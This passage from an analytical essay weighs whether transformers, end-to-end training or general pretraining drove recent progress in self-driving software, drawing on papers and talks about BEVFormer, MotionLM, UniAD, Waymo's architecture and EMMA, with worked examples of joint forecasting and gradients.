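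Restricting attention in this way requires much less computation. At the finest scale the network uses, the six images contain 33,750 feature positions, and comparing all of them with 40,000 cells would require 1.35 billion comparisons. In each of its parallel attention operations, BEVFormer instead takes 16 samples per cell from each camera that can see the cell. When Li and colleagues tried unrestricted attention with a quarter as many cells, training still used about 36 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with about 20 for the restricted version.

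Engineers supply BEVFormer with the camera geometry, and attention compensates for errors in that geometry. BEVFormer is therefore far from a general-purpose network that learns everything from data.

The network also keeps its previous map, shifts it to allow for the car's movement, and uses it to compute each cell of the new one. Li and colleagues took this idea from recurrent networks. Adding it raised the detection score on their validation data from 44.8% to 51.7% and cut the error in estimated speeds from 0.80 to 0.39 metres per second. This matters for the left turn, because an error of 0.8 metres per second in B's speed puts B four metres out of place after five seconds. But memory, rather than a better way of combining cameras, accounts for 6.9 of the 9.2 points by which BEVFormer beat the best earlier method, and a recurrent network could also have supplied a memory.

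### Cubes of space and lanes as tokens

The networks that Tesla presented at its 2022 AI Day gave transformers a larger role. Ashok Elluswamy, now the company's vice president of AI, explained them to researchers the following year. Elluswamy (2023), in *[CVPR'23 WAD] Keynote* described one large transformer block that combines information from the cameras, both current and recent. From its output, the network estimates whether each small cube of space around the car is occupied and how the contents are moving, so it can detect an obstacle that fits no category. Elluswamy said that almost any network could extract the features from the images, which suggests that Tesla regarded the transformer block as the part that mattered.

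A second network predicts lanes one token at a time, in a way Elluswamy called "quite similar" to GPT. Lanes fork, merge and disappear behind other vehicles, and even people with a clear view can disagree about how many there are. If the evidence gives a 60% chance of one lane and a 40% chance of two, a network that must output a single best number may output the average, 1.4 lanes, which matches neither possibility. Sampling tokens instead makes the network choose either one lane or two, and it then predicts the rest of the road to fit that choice.

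This is a good reason to generate roads token by token, but only partly a reason to use transformers, because other networks can also sample tokens. Seff and colleagues cite WaveNet, a convolutional network that generates audio as a sequence of discrete values.

Other developers have used attention for the same purpose. Motional's *Technically Speaking Improving AV Perception Through Transformative Machine Learning* says transformers "really shine" at converting camera images into a top-down view. Motional develops robotaxis and was promoting its own technology. Agreement among Tesla, Motional and a group of academics is still better evidence than praise from any one of them, although they may not have reached it independently, since Tesla had shown its version in public months before BEVFormer appeared.

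### Movements as tokens

The stronger part of the case concerns prediction, where Dolgov saw the bottleneck. Waymo's 2022 model Wayformer addressed how to process information about the scene. In the version that Waymo's later models adopted, a single transformer takes in road lines, traffic-light states and the past movements of road users, and combines them from the first layer. But Wayformer predicts several possible futures for each road user separately, so its forecasts for two cars may be incompatible.

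Seff and colleagues, who worked at Waymo, addressed this by treating traffic as a kind of conversation. MotionLM divides the future into half-second steps and represents each road user's movement in each step as a token. Each token combines one of 13 values for movement along one axis with one of 13 for the other, so the vocabulary has 169 tokens. The values specify how the movement changes from the previous step. If a car covered five metres in the last half-second, the "no change" token moves it another five, while a token for one metre less, which amounts to firm braking, moves it four.

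The model assigns a probability to every possible joint future by multiplying many smaller probabilities:

p(A₁, …, A_T | S) = ∏ₜ ∏ₙ p(a(n, t) | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, S)

Here S is the scene at the start, a(n, t) is the token for road user n at step t, and Aₜ is the set of all road users' tokens at that step. The first product runs over the T time steps and the second over the N road users. Each factor is the probability that one road user makes a particular movement, given the starting scene and what all the road users did in earlier steps.

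The second product assumes that road users move independently of one another within a single step. With eight road users and 169 tokens each, one step has about 6.7 × 10¹⁷ combinations, far too many to list. Under the assumption, the model needs only eight lists of 169 probabilities, or 1,352 numbers. Seff and colleagues justify the assumption by human reaction times. An unimpaired driver generally needs at least half a second to release the accelerator after a car ahead brakes, so reacting in the next step is soon enough.

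### Counting the comparisons

In 2025, Waymo used a larger version of this design to predict the movements of eight road users over 11 seconds (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*). At two steps per second, each road user gets 22 tokens, for a total of 176. These attend to 673 tokens that describe the road, the traffic lights and the previous five seconds of movement. One attention operation of each kind requires the following comparisons.

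| Comparison | Calculation | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Scene tokens with one another | 673 × 673 | 452,929 |
| Movement tokens with scene tokens | 176 × 673 | 118,448 |
| Movement tokens with one another | 176 × 176 | 30,976 |
| Total | | 602,353 |

A mask prevents the model from using later movements to predict earlier ones. Of the 30,976 pairs of movement tokens, only the 14,784 that link a movement to one from an earlier step can influence a forecast.

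Six hundred thousand comparisons per layer is a modest load for a modern processor. By Baniodeh and colleagues' formulas, if each token were a vector of length 512, comparing the scene tokens would take about a fifth as much computation as the rest of their layer. The computation also grows slowly enough for the model to handle a crowded junction. Doubling the number of road users to 16 would quadruple the comparisons among movement tokens and double those between movements and scene. By contrast, the number of combinations of moves, which was 81 in the four-car example, multiplies with every road user added. The model avoids that growth by sampling a manageable number of complete futures.

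MotionLM encoded the scene separately from the viewpoint of each road user, which would take 3.6 million scene comparisons per layer for eight road users. Waymo reduced the computation further in the 2025 version by encoding the scene once, from the viewpoint of the self-driving car.

The transformer's advantage in parallel processing applies mainly to training, when the model receives the true movements up to each step and can process all 22 steps at once. When it makes a forecast, it has to generate the steps in order, as a recurrent network would.

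### How one car's yielding changes another's path

This example uses cars A and B from the left turn, with invented probabilities. In the first half-second, B brakes with probability 0.3 and keeps its speed with probability 0.7. In the next half-second, A starts its turn with probability 0.8 if B has braked and 0.1 if it has not. Multiplying each probability for B by the matching probability for A gives the joint forecast. Overall, A turns with probability 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31. A system that forecasts the cars separately can combine only this overall figure with its forecast for B, which gives the result in the last column.

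| Car B | Car A | Joint forecast | Separate forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Turns | 0.24 | 0.093 |
| Brakes | Waits | 0.06 | 0.207 |
| Keeps speed | Turns | 0.07 | 0.217 |
| Keeps speed | Waits | 0.63 | 0.483 |

Separate forecasts put the probability of the dangerous outcome, in which A turns while B keeps coming, at three times what it should be. They also underestimate the chance that B brakes to let A go. Planning software that relied on them would hesitate unnecessarily at junctions or have to ignore some predicted conflicts.

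In the transformer, B's yielding affects A through attention. Once the model has sampled "brake" for B, it uses that token instead of "no change" to compute new probabilities for A's next step. If A then turns, the forecast for car C changes half a second later. C's token can also depend directly on B's braking, since attention reaches every earlier step.

Seff and colleagues measured the effect by removing attention between road users after the first moment of the forecast. Predicted paths then overlapped, as in a collision, 38% more often. In one of their examples, the model forecasts a pedestrian alone and the most likely path crosses the road, but when the model is given the turn that a nearby car actually made, it predicts that the pedestrian will wait.

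The 38% is good evidence that forecasts should depend on one another. It is weaker evidence for transformers, because the reduced model was also a transformer. The test removed a flow of information but didn't try another way to provide it. The formula above doesn't require attention either. Seff and colleagues acknowledge earlier models that also generated joint futures step by step, though these used additional hidden variables to produce varied outcomes. A recurrent or graph network could in principle compute the same probabilities, but how well it would do so and how much computation it would need are separate questions.

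Seff and colleagues also warn about judging such models by their scores. They compared two ways of using one road user's path to predict another's. In one, the model was given only what the first road user had done so far. In the other, it was given the first road user's entire future. Including the future improved the main accuracy score by 8.2%, compared with 3.7% for the restricted version, but it made the forecasts worse for planning. For example, a self-driving car may be waiting behind another car. In recorded traffic, when the rear car moves off, the front car has nearly always moved first. A model given a future in which the rear car moves can therefore predict that the front car will move too, which makes driving forward look safe. Acting on that forecast would cause a rear-end crash. Hiding the future prevents this particular mistake, though Seff and colleagues add that it doesn't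 teach the model what causes what.

### Learned descriptions in place of chosen ones

MotionLM forecasts from positions, speeds, boxes and road lines, so it can't take account of a pedestrian who is looking at a phone. Waymo designed MoST to supply such details by adding learned descriptions to the boxes. According to Understanding AI, a pretrained image model separates the scene into road users, other objects such as traffic cones and mailboxes, and patches of road ten metres square. A second network gives each element a vector, a list of numbers whose meaning nobody chooses in advance. Training adjusts the vectors to improve the prediction network's forecasts of movement, so a pedestrian's vector can come to include the position of their head if that helps.

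A transformer suits this arrangement because it can compare any tokens that have the same length. It can process a bus, a fallen mattress and a flooded patch of road together, without engineers having to define a category for the mattress. However, end-to-end training makes the vectors useful, and the pretrained image model contributes too. MoST shows how well transformers work in combination with other changes, so it can't isolate what transformers contribute.

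Waymo still uses conventional code to calculate the boxes. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo probably kept them because large models are poor at geometry, and that the boxes give the prediction network a head start.

### Planning and simulation with the same network

Dolgov's claim also covered planning and simulation, and a joint forecaster can be adapted to both. Baniodeh and colleagues turned theirs into a planner by adding the car's intended route and training it further to output only the self-driving car's movements. The extra training took at most about a thousandth of the computation used for the original training. Ten times a second, the planner generates 128 possible paths, and the car follows one chosen by a simple rule, which favors paths that lie close to the others and make good progress along the route. The planner failed less often when the original training used more computation,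 but it drove only in simulation.

A simulator needs other road users to react to the self-driving car. If the software brakes where the human driver in a recording did not, a recorded car behind will drive straight through it. If the simulator instead samples movements from a model that forecasts all road users jointly, the car behind brakes. In March 2026 Dolgov told Cheeky Pint, an interview series run by John Collison of the payments company Stripe, that Waymo's driving model and its simulator descend from one large foundation model. Both have to represent how people on the road respond to one another.

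The best argument for giving transformers the main credit is that the same design can be used for perception, prediction, planning and simulation. If transformers had helped only with prediction, they would be one improvement among many. Instead, a company can replace several specialised programs with versions of one network, and an advance in one version can carry over to the others. According to Dolgov, convolutional networks never became that general.

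### "Exactly"

In the same conversation, Collison asked whether Waymo could have had a successful service in 2015 if it had known then what it knows now. Dolgov said no, because later breakthroughs, mainly in AI but also in areas such as computing hardware, were "critically important". He called transformers a very general architecture and said that a lot depends on how a company applies them. When Collison added that Waymo's success "didn't just fall out of Transformers", Dolgov answered "Exactly" and said that architecture matters but that much of the result depends "primarily" on metrics, evaluation, training recipes and data.

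In the 2024 interview, too, Dolgov said that transformers and other advances in AI gave Waymo a huge boost but were "just not enough", since the hardest problems lie in very rare events. In both interviews he rejects the idea that transformers were sufficient. His answer about 2015 supports the claim that AI breakthroughs as a group were necessary, but not that transformers in particular were, and a convolutional network from 2012 is not the only difference between the software of 2015 and that of 2026. His 2026 statement suggests that architecture was not the factor that contributed most.

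Commercial interest could explain some of this emphasis. Anyone can use a transformer, because Vaswani and colleagues published the design. Competitors can't as easily copy Waymo's data, its simulator or its years of experience in deciding whether a release is safe. An executive who wants to show that the company's lead will last has good reason to stress these advantages. The statement is still some evidence, since Dolgov had earlier given transformers so much credit and could have done so again.

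The reply also depends on whether we want to explain the gap between companies or the improvement over time. Every developer has had access to transformers since 2017, so transformers alone can't explain why Waymo had driverless taxis in several cities before Tesla did. They could still explain why many companies' software improved during the same few years. Metrics and data may account for most of the gap between companies, while a shared design accounts for much of the improvement over time.

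Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, two years before Wayformer and three before MotionLM, which is a problem for the strongest version of the view. Companies may use a method long before they publish it, so Waymo's 2020 cars may already have used transformers. If they did not, transformers were not necessary for driverless taxis on the wide streets of Phoenix, though they might still have been necessary in the denser traffic of San Francisco.

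### Published models and the software in the cars

Research papers are an uncertain guide to which models run in cars. MotionLM got its best results by sampling 512 futures from each of eight separately trained copies of the model. Seff and colleagues listed distillation into a faster model as future work for cases where speed is critical. BEVFormer processed 1.7 sets of images per second on a data-centre processor. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour would cover about eight metres between one map and the next. Most of the delay came from the convolutional network that processed the images, which took 391 of the 540 milliseconds, rather than from attention. Li and colleagues also built a version with one layer of attention instead of six, which cut the time spent on attention from 130 milliseconds to 25 and lowered the detection score by only 1.6 points.

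Understanding AI counted at least eight papers about transformers that Waymo published between 2022 and September 2024, and Dolgov told Collison that the architecture powers Waymo's models. This is good evidence that Waymo uses transformers, but it doesn't show which of the published designs reached the cars, when they did, or what they replaced.

At Tesla, by contrast, Karpathy and Elluswamy described networks that they said ran in the company's cars, and Elluswamy put the number of vehicles with the software at about 400,000 in 2023. They showed videos but gave no measurements of how much the transformer blocks had improved the driving. The cars' crash record could not provide that measurement either, because a human supervised every car.

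## The view that end-to-end training made the difference

The networks that Tesla presented in 2021 and 2022 passed their maps and objects to planning software that still included a lot of hand-written code. Tesla has since replaced most of that code with a single network, trained end to end to turn camera video into steering and acceleration. Customers began to receive the new design in early 2024, as version 12 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised). TMTPost's *让人类交出方向盘* (2026), a Chinese history of the system, reports that the code shrank from 300,000 lines to 2,000. Tesla's cars already used transformers by then, so if version 12 drove much better than earlier versions, the improvement may have had another cause, which Tesla says was end-to-end training.

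### Puddles, chickens and geese

Elluswamy explained the change in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), a talk to computer-vision researchers in which he also promoted Tesla's robotaxis and invited engineers to join the company. He said Tesla had used a modular system because it was easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values is really difficult". For example, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour can stop in 24 metres by braking at 4 metres per second squared, or in 48 metres by braking half as hard. Both may be safe, and which one people prefer depends on the speed and the situation.

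One of Elluswamy's videos shows a large puddle on the car's side of a two-way road. A rule against entering the oncoming lane conflicts with a rule against driving through deep water, and the right choice also depends on how far ahead the car can see. In another pair of clips, a Tesla waits for chickens to cross the road, including a straggler, and reverses around geese that are standing still. Elluswamy joked in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), a February talk, that engineers would need a "chicken leg detector" to pass the distinction between crossing and standing birds through a hand-written interface.

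The puddle example is an argument against hand-written planning rules, but a developer could drop those rules without adopting end-to-end training. A planner could learn the trade-off from human driving, as long as a separate perception module reported the puddle and the visible stretch of road. The Waymo planner that Baniodeh and colleagues tested learned from positions and road lines rather than pixels. The bird example is a better argument for end-to-end training, because a perception module can't report the movement of the birds' legs to the planner if the interface between them has no field for it.

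An interface between perception and planning had limited Tesla before. From 2014 its cars used a chip from the supplier Mobileye for perception, while Tesla wrote the planning software. A former engineer in the industry told TMTPost that Tesla could neither see nor change what was on Mobileye's side of the interface, and that this badly hampered development. But this barrier existed because two companies split the work, and Tesla removed it by writing its own perception software, years before version 12.

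Elluswamy's most impressive clip shows a car ahead losing control on a wet road. The Tesla brakes at about 4 metres per second squared while the other car is still sliding out of the Tesla's path, before that car hits the barrier and bounces back. Elluswamy credits this to an end-to-end system with "a ton of data", so even he does not attribute the result to the training method alone.

### Wayve's single driver

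Wayve, a London company that Alex Kendall co-founded in 2017, has argued for longer than Tesla that a single learned system should drive the car. In *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a November 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital, Kendall said that older companies also use neural networks but still connect them through hand-designed interfaces and depend on detailed maps. He argued that no training set can contain everything a car will meet, so the system has to reason about things it hasn't seen. On a drive that day, for example, the car had to judge whether it could pass a road worker who was rolling something out across a pedestrian crossing but didn't mean to step into the road.

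Kendall cites how quickly Wayve adapts to new places. In September 2025, Wayve showed journalists a Nissan driving in central Tokyo, four months after first driving there. When Wayve moved from Britain to the United States, it needed hundreds of hours of local data to get within 10% of its best performance, and it has needed less for each market since. Kendall attributes much of this to training on varied vehicles, sensors and countries. A system that represents objects explicitly might adapt just as quickly if it learned from equally varied data, but Wayve has not published that comparison.

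Wayve's business depends on the argument, since it sells one system to many carmakers and can't afford to rebuild it for each. In February 2026 it announced $1.5 billion in funding. Kendall linked the funding to a market of "every vehicle that moves" in a statement published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. Wayve's cars began carrying Uber passengers in London in September 2026, but IoT Insider reports that a licensed driver stays aboard to supervise.

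### How a planning error reaches perception

Both companies rely on the way training corrects a network. Take the pedestrian waiting at the kerb in the left turn, and reduce the driving system to two weights. Perception multiplies a cue in the image, x, by a weight a to get a feature h, which represents how ready the pedestrian looks to step out. The planner multiplies h by a weight c to get the braking b, in metres per second squared:

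h = a·x and b = c·h

Suppose x = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 2. The feature is 0.5, so the system brakes at 1. The human driver in the recording braked at 3. Training expresses the error as a loss, L = ½(b − 3)², which here equals 2. The software then calculates how fast the loss would change with each number. It works out these rates, called gradients, from the output backwards, using each result to get the next.

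| Quantity | Calculation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Braking, b | b − 3 | −2 |
| Planner's weight, c | −2 × h | −1 |
| Feature, h | −2 × c | −4 |
| Perception's weight, a | −4 × x | −4 |

A negative gradient means that raising the number would reduce the loss. If each weight moves by a tenth of its gradient, c rises to 2.1 and a to 0.9, and the system brakes at 1.89. If engineers trained only the planner, braking would rise to just 1.05. The braking error alone strengthened the cue, without anyone having to label the pedestrian as about to step out.

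If perception instead passes on only a 1 when h is above 0.3 and a 0 otherwise, raising a slightly from 0.5 leaves the output at 1. The gradient at that point is therefore zero, and training can't use the planner's error to adjust perception. A box with seven numbers can carry a gradient, but that gradient can only improve those seven numbers, not add an eighth for where the pedestrian is looking.

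This procedure does not need a transformer. ALVINN and DAVE-2 also passed steering errors back through all their layers. The procedure can strengthen responses to irrelevant details, which Elluswamy describes as the hardest part of learning from so much input. For example, if branches were swaying whenever the human braked, training would strengthen the response to branches too. Tesla's network takes in roughly two billion tokens and produces only two numbers, steering and acceleration, so a human's driving gives it very little guidance about which inputs mattered. Developers can provide more guidance by also training the network to detect objects, lanes and movements.

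### UniAD's ablation

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested how much these extra tasks help in a system called UniAD. Their paper, *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Wuhan University and the AI company SenseTime, and won the best-paper award at a leading computer-vision conference. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls UniAD a conceptual turning point because it organised the whole driving system around the final plan.

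UniAD uses BEVFormer's method to build a map from the cameras. A tracking module then represents each road user with a vector of 256 numbers, which it updates from frame to frame. A mapping module does the same for lanes and crossings. In the motion module, road users' vectors, including the self-driving car's own, attend to one another and to the map, and the module forecasts six possible paths for each road user. A fourth module predicts which areas will be occupied. The planner combines the car's vector with a command such as "turn left" and produces a path.

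The modules still output boxes, lanes and forecasts, and training scores them on each. But they pass vectors to one another instead of boxes, so gradients from planning errors can flow back through the whole chain. Hu and colleagues point out that earlier systems often broke this chain by using boxes in ways that block gradients, or by discarding overlapping detections and losing information. But they first trained perception alone for six passes through the data, then everything together for 20, because they found this more stable.

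Their ablation compared the following versions on recorded drives.

| Version | Average distance from the human's path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Path only, no intermediate tasks | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| All tasks, but with separate outputs from shared features | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
| Tracking, mapping and motion feed the planner | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| The same, plus occupancy forecasts | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

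The full system's collision rate was 44% lower than that of the version that went straight from images to a path. In all four versions, planning errors could adjust the shared image features. The versions differed in structure, so the result doesn't show that end-to-end training itself reduced collisions. The experiment supports training end to end *with* explicit intermediate tasks, and it is evidence against the simplest form of the single network that Tesla and Wayve promote.

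Some of the improvement also came from a conventional calculation. While driving, UniAD shifts its planned path away from areas it expects to be occupied. The versions without occupancy forecasts could not do this. In a separate test of the planner, this adjustment cut the collision rate three seconds ahead from 1.39% to 1.05%, but increased the distance between the planned path and the human driver's one second ahead from 0.44 to 0.54 metres.

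All of these are open-loop scores, and *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) notes that Hu and colleagues did not test the system in a closed loop. *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024) describes a small network that matches the best methods on both measures using only the car's own motion, with no view of the road. The differences between UniAD's versions may still be real, but open-loop scores on this dataset are weak evidence of good driving.

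*UniTeD* (2026) tests the question more directly by comparing a system with separate perception and planning to one that learns them together, using the same type of planner in both. The combined system scored 2.8 points higher on a 100-point scale that covers collisions, progress and comfort. This supports the claim that separating perception and planning hurts performance, although the gain is modest and the systems differed in both their training and how their parts were connected.

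UniAD also makes it harder to treat end-to-end training as a rival explanation to transformers. Each of its perception and prediction modules is a transformer, and Hu and colleagues call the vectors that connect them the key component. Attention gives engineers a convenient way to connect many modules without reducing everything to bounding boxes. If transformers made end-to-end training practical for complex systems, they are partly responsible for what it achieved.

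### Waymo's three components

Fans of Tesla often describe Waymo's software as a collection of hand-written rules. In December 2025, however, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described a system that the company trains end to end while keeping explicit objects. It has three main parts:

1. The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs objects and their attributes, along with learned vectors, and is built for fast reactions.
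2. The driving vision-language model takes camera data and handles unusual scenes that require more general knowledge. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lanes may be physically clear, but this part can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.
3. The world decoder takes the output of both. It predicts what other road users will do, produces a detailed map, and generates paths for the car along with signals for checking them.

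Training uses errors in the decoder's output to adjust both parts that feed it. The encoder can then learn what to put in its vectors, as in MoST, while still outputting each pedestrian's position explicitly. The full model is too large for a car, so Waymo distills it into a smaller one with a similar structure. A separate layer on the car checks the paths the smaller model generates.

Waymo's head of AI foundations, Drago Anguelov, has argued that "end-to-end" refers to a training strategy, not an architecture. "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end," he said in a March 2025 interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. He favours a few large components because they simplify development, but said "there is no consensus yet if it should be one component".

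Waymo's system supports Anguelov's point about terminology, but it does not show that end-to-end training produced the company's safety record. Waymo did not say when it began training its cars' software this way, and its reduction in injury crashes has changed little since its earliest published results.

The label also has commercial value. *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* quotes Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that the approach can give a struggling robotaxi company "another bite at the apple". Investors may be more patient with a company that says it has started again with a better method. Waymo, too, benefits from describing its system as modern.

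### Explicit objects as an aid or a ceiling

In a June 2026 talk also titled *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy said that a modular system looks good on paper but has a low ceiling. This criticism is plausible for a pipeline whose planner receives only boxes, but it applies less clearly to Waymo's design, which passes learned vectors along with the boxes.

| System | What the planner receives | Do planning errors adjust perception? | Use of explicit objects while driving |
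|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional pipeline | Boxes, labels and maps | No | The planner depends on them |
| UniAD | Learned vectors | Yes | Occupancy forecasts shift the path |
| Waymo | Learned vectors, objects and road elements | Yes | They support prediction and path checks |
| Tesla, by Elluswamy's account | Features inside one network | Yes | Optional, mainly for debugging |

Waymo and Tesla therefore agree that planning errors should be used to train perception. They disagree about whether the car should also rely on objects and road elements that engineers have defined. Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that concepts such as an object, a road or a speed limit are correct but "not sufficient", and that "they're not generality limiting". Kendall thinks that combining learned and rule-based systems often brings "the worst of both worlds", or at least adds cost and complexity.

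Adding objects to the vectors does not discard any information, so the simplest version of Tesla's argument does not apply to this design. The objects could still do harm in other ways. They use computing power that could run a larger network, and a planner that has learned to rely on them may make mistakes when they are wrong, even if the vectors contain the correct information. Whether these problems matter depends on how the system performs.

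### Latency and spatial accuracy

Elluswamy says that using a single network makes timing predictable. Hand-written code can take longer in some scenes than in others because it follows different branches, whereas a network that does the same calculations on every frame takes about the same time for each. Tesla sends commands to the car 36 times a second, so at 50 kilometres per hour the car moves about 39 centimetres between commands.

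Dolgov also appeals to speed, but he is comparing Waymo's system with a large language-based model that produces its reasoning token by token, which can take a long and unpredictable time. If an object appears from behind a parked car, he told Understanding AI, "milliseconds really matter", so Waymo has a separate fast encoder alongside the slower model. Tesla deals with the same problem by letting its network act directly in most situations and generate reasoning only when it has time.

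Explicit outputs don't have to make a system slow, either. UniAD's modules run one after another, but *PARA-Drive* (2024) describes an end-to-end system that runs its modules in parallel and is nearly three times as fast. Speed is a good reason to avoid long chains and open-ended reasoning, but it isn't enough to rule out explicit objects.

Waymo's case is stronger on spatial accuracy. According to Understanding AI, models built on general vision and language training can misjudge where objects are, overlook them or report ones that aren't there. Waymo's encoder matches lidar distances to camera pixels, so it has a direct measurement of each object's position. Tesla responds that its network can reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from its cameras. Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) gives Elluswamy's figure of about 220 milliseconds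 per reconstruction, compared with tens of minutes for conventional methods. He showed videos of the results but gave no distance errors, and Waymo gave none for its encoder.

Using lidar and giving the planner an explicit list of objects are separate choices, though they are easy to confuse because Waymo does both and Tesla does neither. Kendall trains a single learned model on data from cars with only cameras and from cars with radar and lidar, so a system can have precise distance measurements without passing such a list to its planner.

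Joint training barely changed UniAD's perception scores. Its tracking score was 0.348 when Hu and colleagues trained tracking alone and 0.358 in the full system, while its lane score went from 0.305 to 0.302. If joint training improves driving, it probably does so by preserving details that standard perception scores don't measure, rather than by locating cars and lanes more accurately.

### Debugging and proof of safety

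Elluswamy has conceded that modular systems are easier to debug. His remedy is to train the network to produce extra outputs, such as objects, traffic lights, road edges and explanations in ordinary language. Engineers can add these outputs during training and remove them when the car is driving. If the car gets too close to a parked vehicle, they can check whether the network misjudged the vehicle's position.

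Such a check can mislead, because the network may compute the right position without using it to steer. Hu and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in some scenes, where UniAD's tracking module failed to detect an object but the planned path remained reasonable. This makes the system more robust to one module's mistakes, but it also means engineers can't rely on the list of detected objects to explain what the car did. The same thing could happen in Waymo's system, where the decoder also receives vectors whose meaning nobody chose.

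Kendall thinks it is naive to expect engineers to be able to trace each action of a complex intelligent machine to a single cause. He may be right, but a company that removes the driver still has to show that the car is safe enough. Waymo's system uses explicit objects, which give the company two ways to show this that it wouldn't have with a network without them. Engineers can test whether the encoder finds what is in a scene, separately from how the car responds. They can also have the car reject any path that would pass through a detected object, however the network produced that path. Dolgov told Understanding AI that a monolithic model makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale". His example was EMMA, Waymo's own research prototype, not the software in Tesla's cars.

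A layer that checks paths also has limits. Where it relies on the objects the encoder detects, it may approve a path through a pedestrian the encoder has missed. Strict rules would also bring back the puddle problem, since a ban on crossing the centre line would block the sensible way round the puddle. The layer can catch clear errors, but it can't make up for a network that plans poor paths. Waymo says that explicit objects and road elements support safety checks while the car drives, and that the world decoder supplies further signals for those checks. It doesn't say how often the layer rejects a path, so outsiders can't tell how much of the safety record is due to the layer.

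Tesla's cars carry two processors, each with its own power supply and copy of the network. Elluswamy says the processors cross-check each other. This protects against a chip failure, but much less against an error in the network, because two copies given the same scene are likely to make the same mistake. Tesla relies mainly on testing the whole system, on the road and in a simulator. Such testing could eventually provide convincing evidence of safety, but a million unsupervised miles was far too few, and each major change to the network weakens the evidence from earlier versions.

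So far, explicit objects have not stopped Waymo from expanding quickly. That does not prove that the objects helped, because Waymo also started earlier and uses different sensors. But if they limit how well a car can drive, that limit is above the level needed to run the largest driverless service in the United States.

### What Tesla and Wayve have disclosed

Tesla has described its network's inputs and outputs, but very little about how the network works in between. The inputs are camera video, the car's motion, audio, maps and navigation. Elluswamy estimated their size by dividing the video into patches of five by five pixels. Seven cameras with five million pixels each, running at 36 frames a second for 30 seconds, give about 1.5 billion patches. A basic transformer that compared every pair would need more than 2 × 10¹⁸ comparisons in each layer, which is impossible on a car's computer.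 Tesla must therefore shrink the input or restrict attention, and Elluswamy did not explain how. He also did not say whether the new network still contains the transformer blocks that Tesla showed in 2021 and 2022. Tesla calls the network "single", from which we can tell that it trains the parts together, but not how distinct they are.

Wayve has disclosed a little more about its system's structure, and the details fit poorly with a pure single network. Understanding AI noted that Wayve's diagram of it includes a "safety expert sub-system". Wayve has also written about an emergency reflex that can draw on additional sensors. This sounds somewhat like Waymo's fast encoder, though too little is public to say how similar they are. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that Wayve can't simply add data and hope hallucinations go away, and that it needs an architecture that is safe by design.

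Understanding AI suspects that Tesla and Wayve play down the modular parts of their systems because investors like the idea of a radical break with Waymo. The suspicion is reasonable but unproven. Either company could test its claim by training its network with and without explicit object representations feeding the driving decisions, using the same data and amount of computation, and publishing the closed-loop results. Neither has done so. The nearest public substitute is UniAD's open-loop results, which suggest that keeping some structure helps.

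## The view that general pretraining made the difference

End-to-end training uses planning errors to improve perception, but only for the kinds of scene that appear in the recordings. A fleet may drive millions of miles and record very few burning cars. Those recordings show only that the driver turned round, not what a fire is or why it is dangerous. A model pretrained on images and text from the internet has learned from many pictures and descriptions of fires, floods and uniformed officers. On this view, driving software improved because developers began to build on such models.

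Understanding AI gives the example of a police officer directing traffic around a crashed vehicle. The software has to interpret the officer's hand signals and predict what other drivers will do while the usual rules are suspended. If the officer waved the car through a left turn against a red light, a planner trained only on ordinary junctions would probably keep the car stopped.

A pretrained model could help by supplying better visual features, by supplying facts about the world, or by reasoning in words before the car acts. Researchers have tested these separately, with quite different results.

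### A path written as text

Waymo built a research model, EMMA, to see how well a general model could drive with almost nothing added. Waymo took a small version of Gemini, Google's vision-language model, and trained it further on driving (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, *EMMA*, 2024). Waymo and Google share a parent company, so a good result would also reflect well on Gemini.

EMMA takes in camera images from around the car, along with text giving a command such as "turn left" and the car's recent positions. Its output is also text. In one published example, the car is pulling away at about four metres per second, and the output begins "0.83, 0.01 and 1.72, 0.01". This puts the car 0.83 metres ahead and a centimetre to one side after a fifth of a second, then 1.72 metres ahead after another fifth. The output has 25 of these pairs, and the last puts the car 31.83 metres ahead after five seconds.

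Like MotionLM, Gemini generates its answer one token at a time, each based on the input and the tokens before it. Training raises the probability of the text that describes the path the human driver took, so nobody has to label anything.

Plain digits need more tokens than MotionLM's special vocabulary of movements, but Gemini's pretrained weights already process them. Hwang and colleagues found that separating the points of a lane with words and semicolons, as in ordinary writing, improved lane detection by up to 10%, which they attribute to Gemini's language training. This benefit of pretraining comes from familiarity with written text rather than knowledge of roads.

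EMMA can also write out reasons. It describes the scene, lists the important objects with their coordinates and behavior, and picks one of 12 decisions, such as "keep speed, then brake". To make the training examples, Waymo's existing perception and prediction models chose the important objects, Gemini described them, and a simple rule derived the decision from how the car's speed actually changed.

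### EMMA with and without Gemini's training

The most useful experiment in the paper compares EMMA with a copy that started from random weights. Both learned from nuScenes, a public dataset with about six hours of training data. The score is the average distance between the model's planned path and the human driver's path over the next three seconds.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| EMMA, random start | 0.37 m |
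| Small network that receives no camera images | 0.35 m |
| EMMA, starting from Gemini | 0.32 m |
| EMMA, starting from Gemini, plus Waymo's own driving data | 0.29 m |

The two nuScenes-only versions of EMMA have the same design and the same driving data, so the difference of five centimetres, or 14%, is due to pretraining. The random-start version is also a large transformer, but it did worse than a small network with no view of the road. With so little driving data, the transformer design was not enough by itself.

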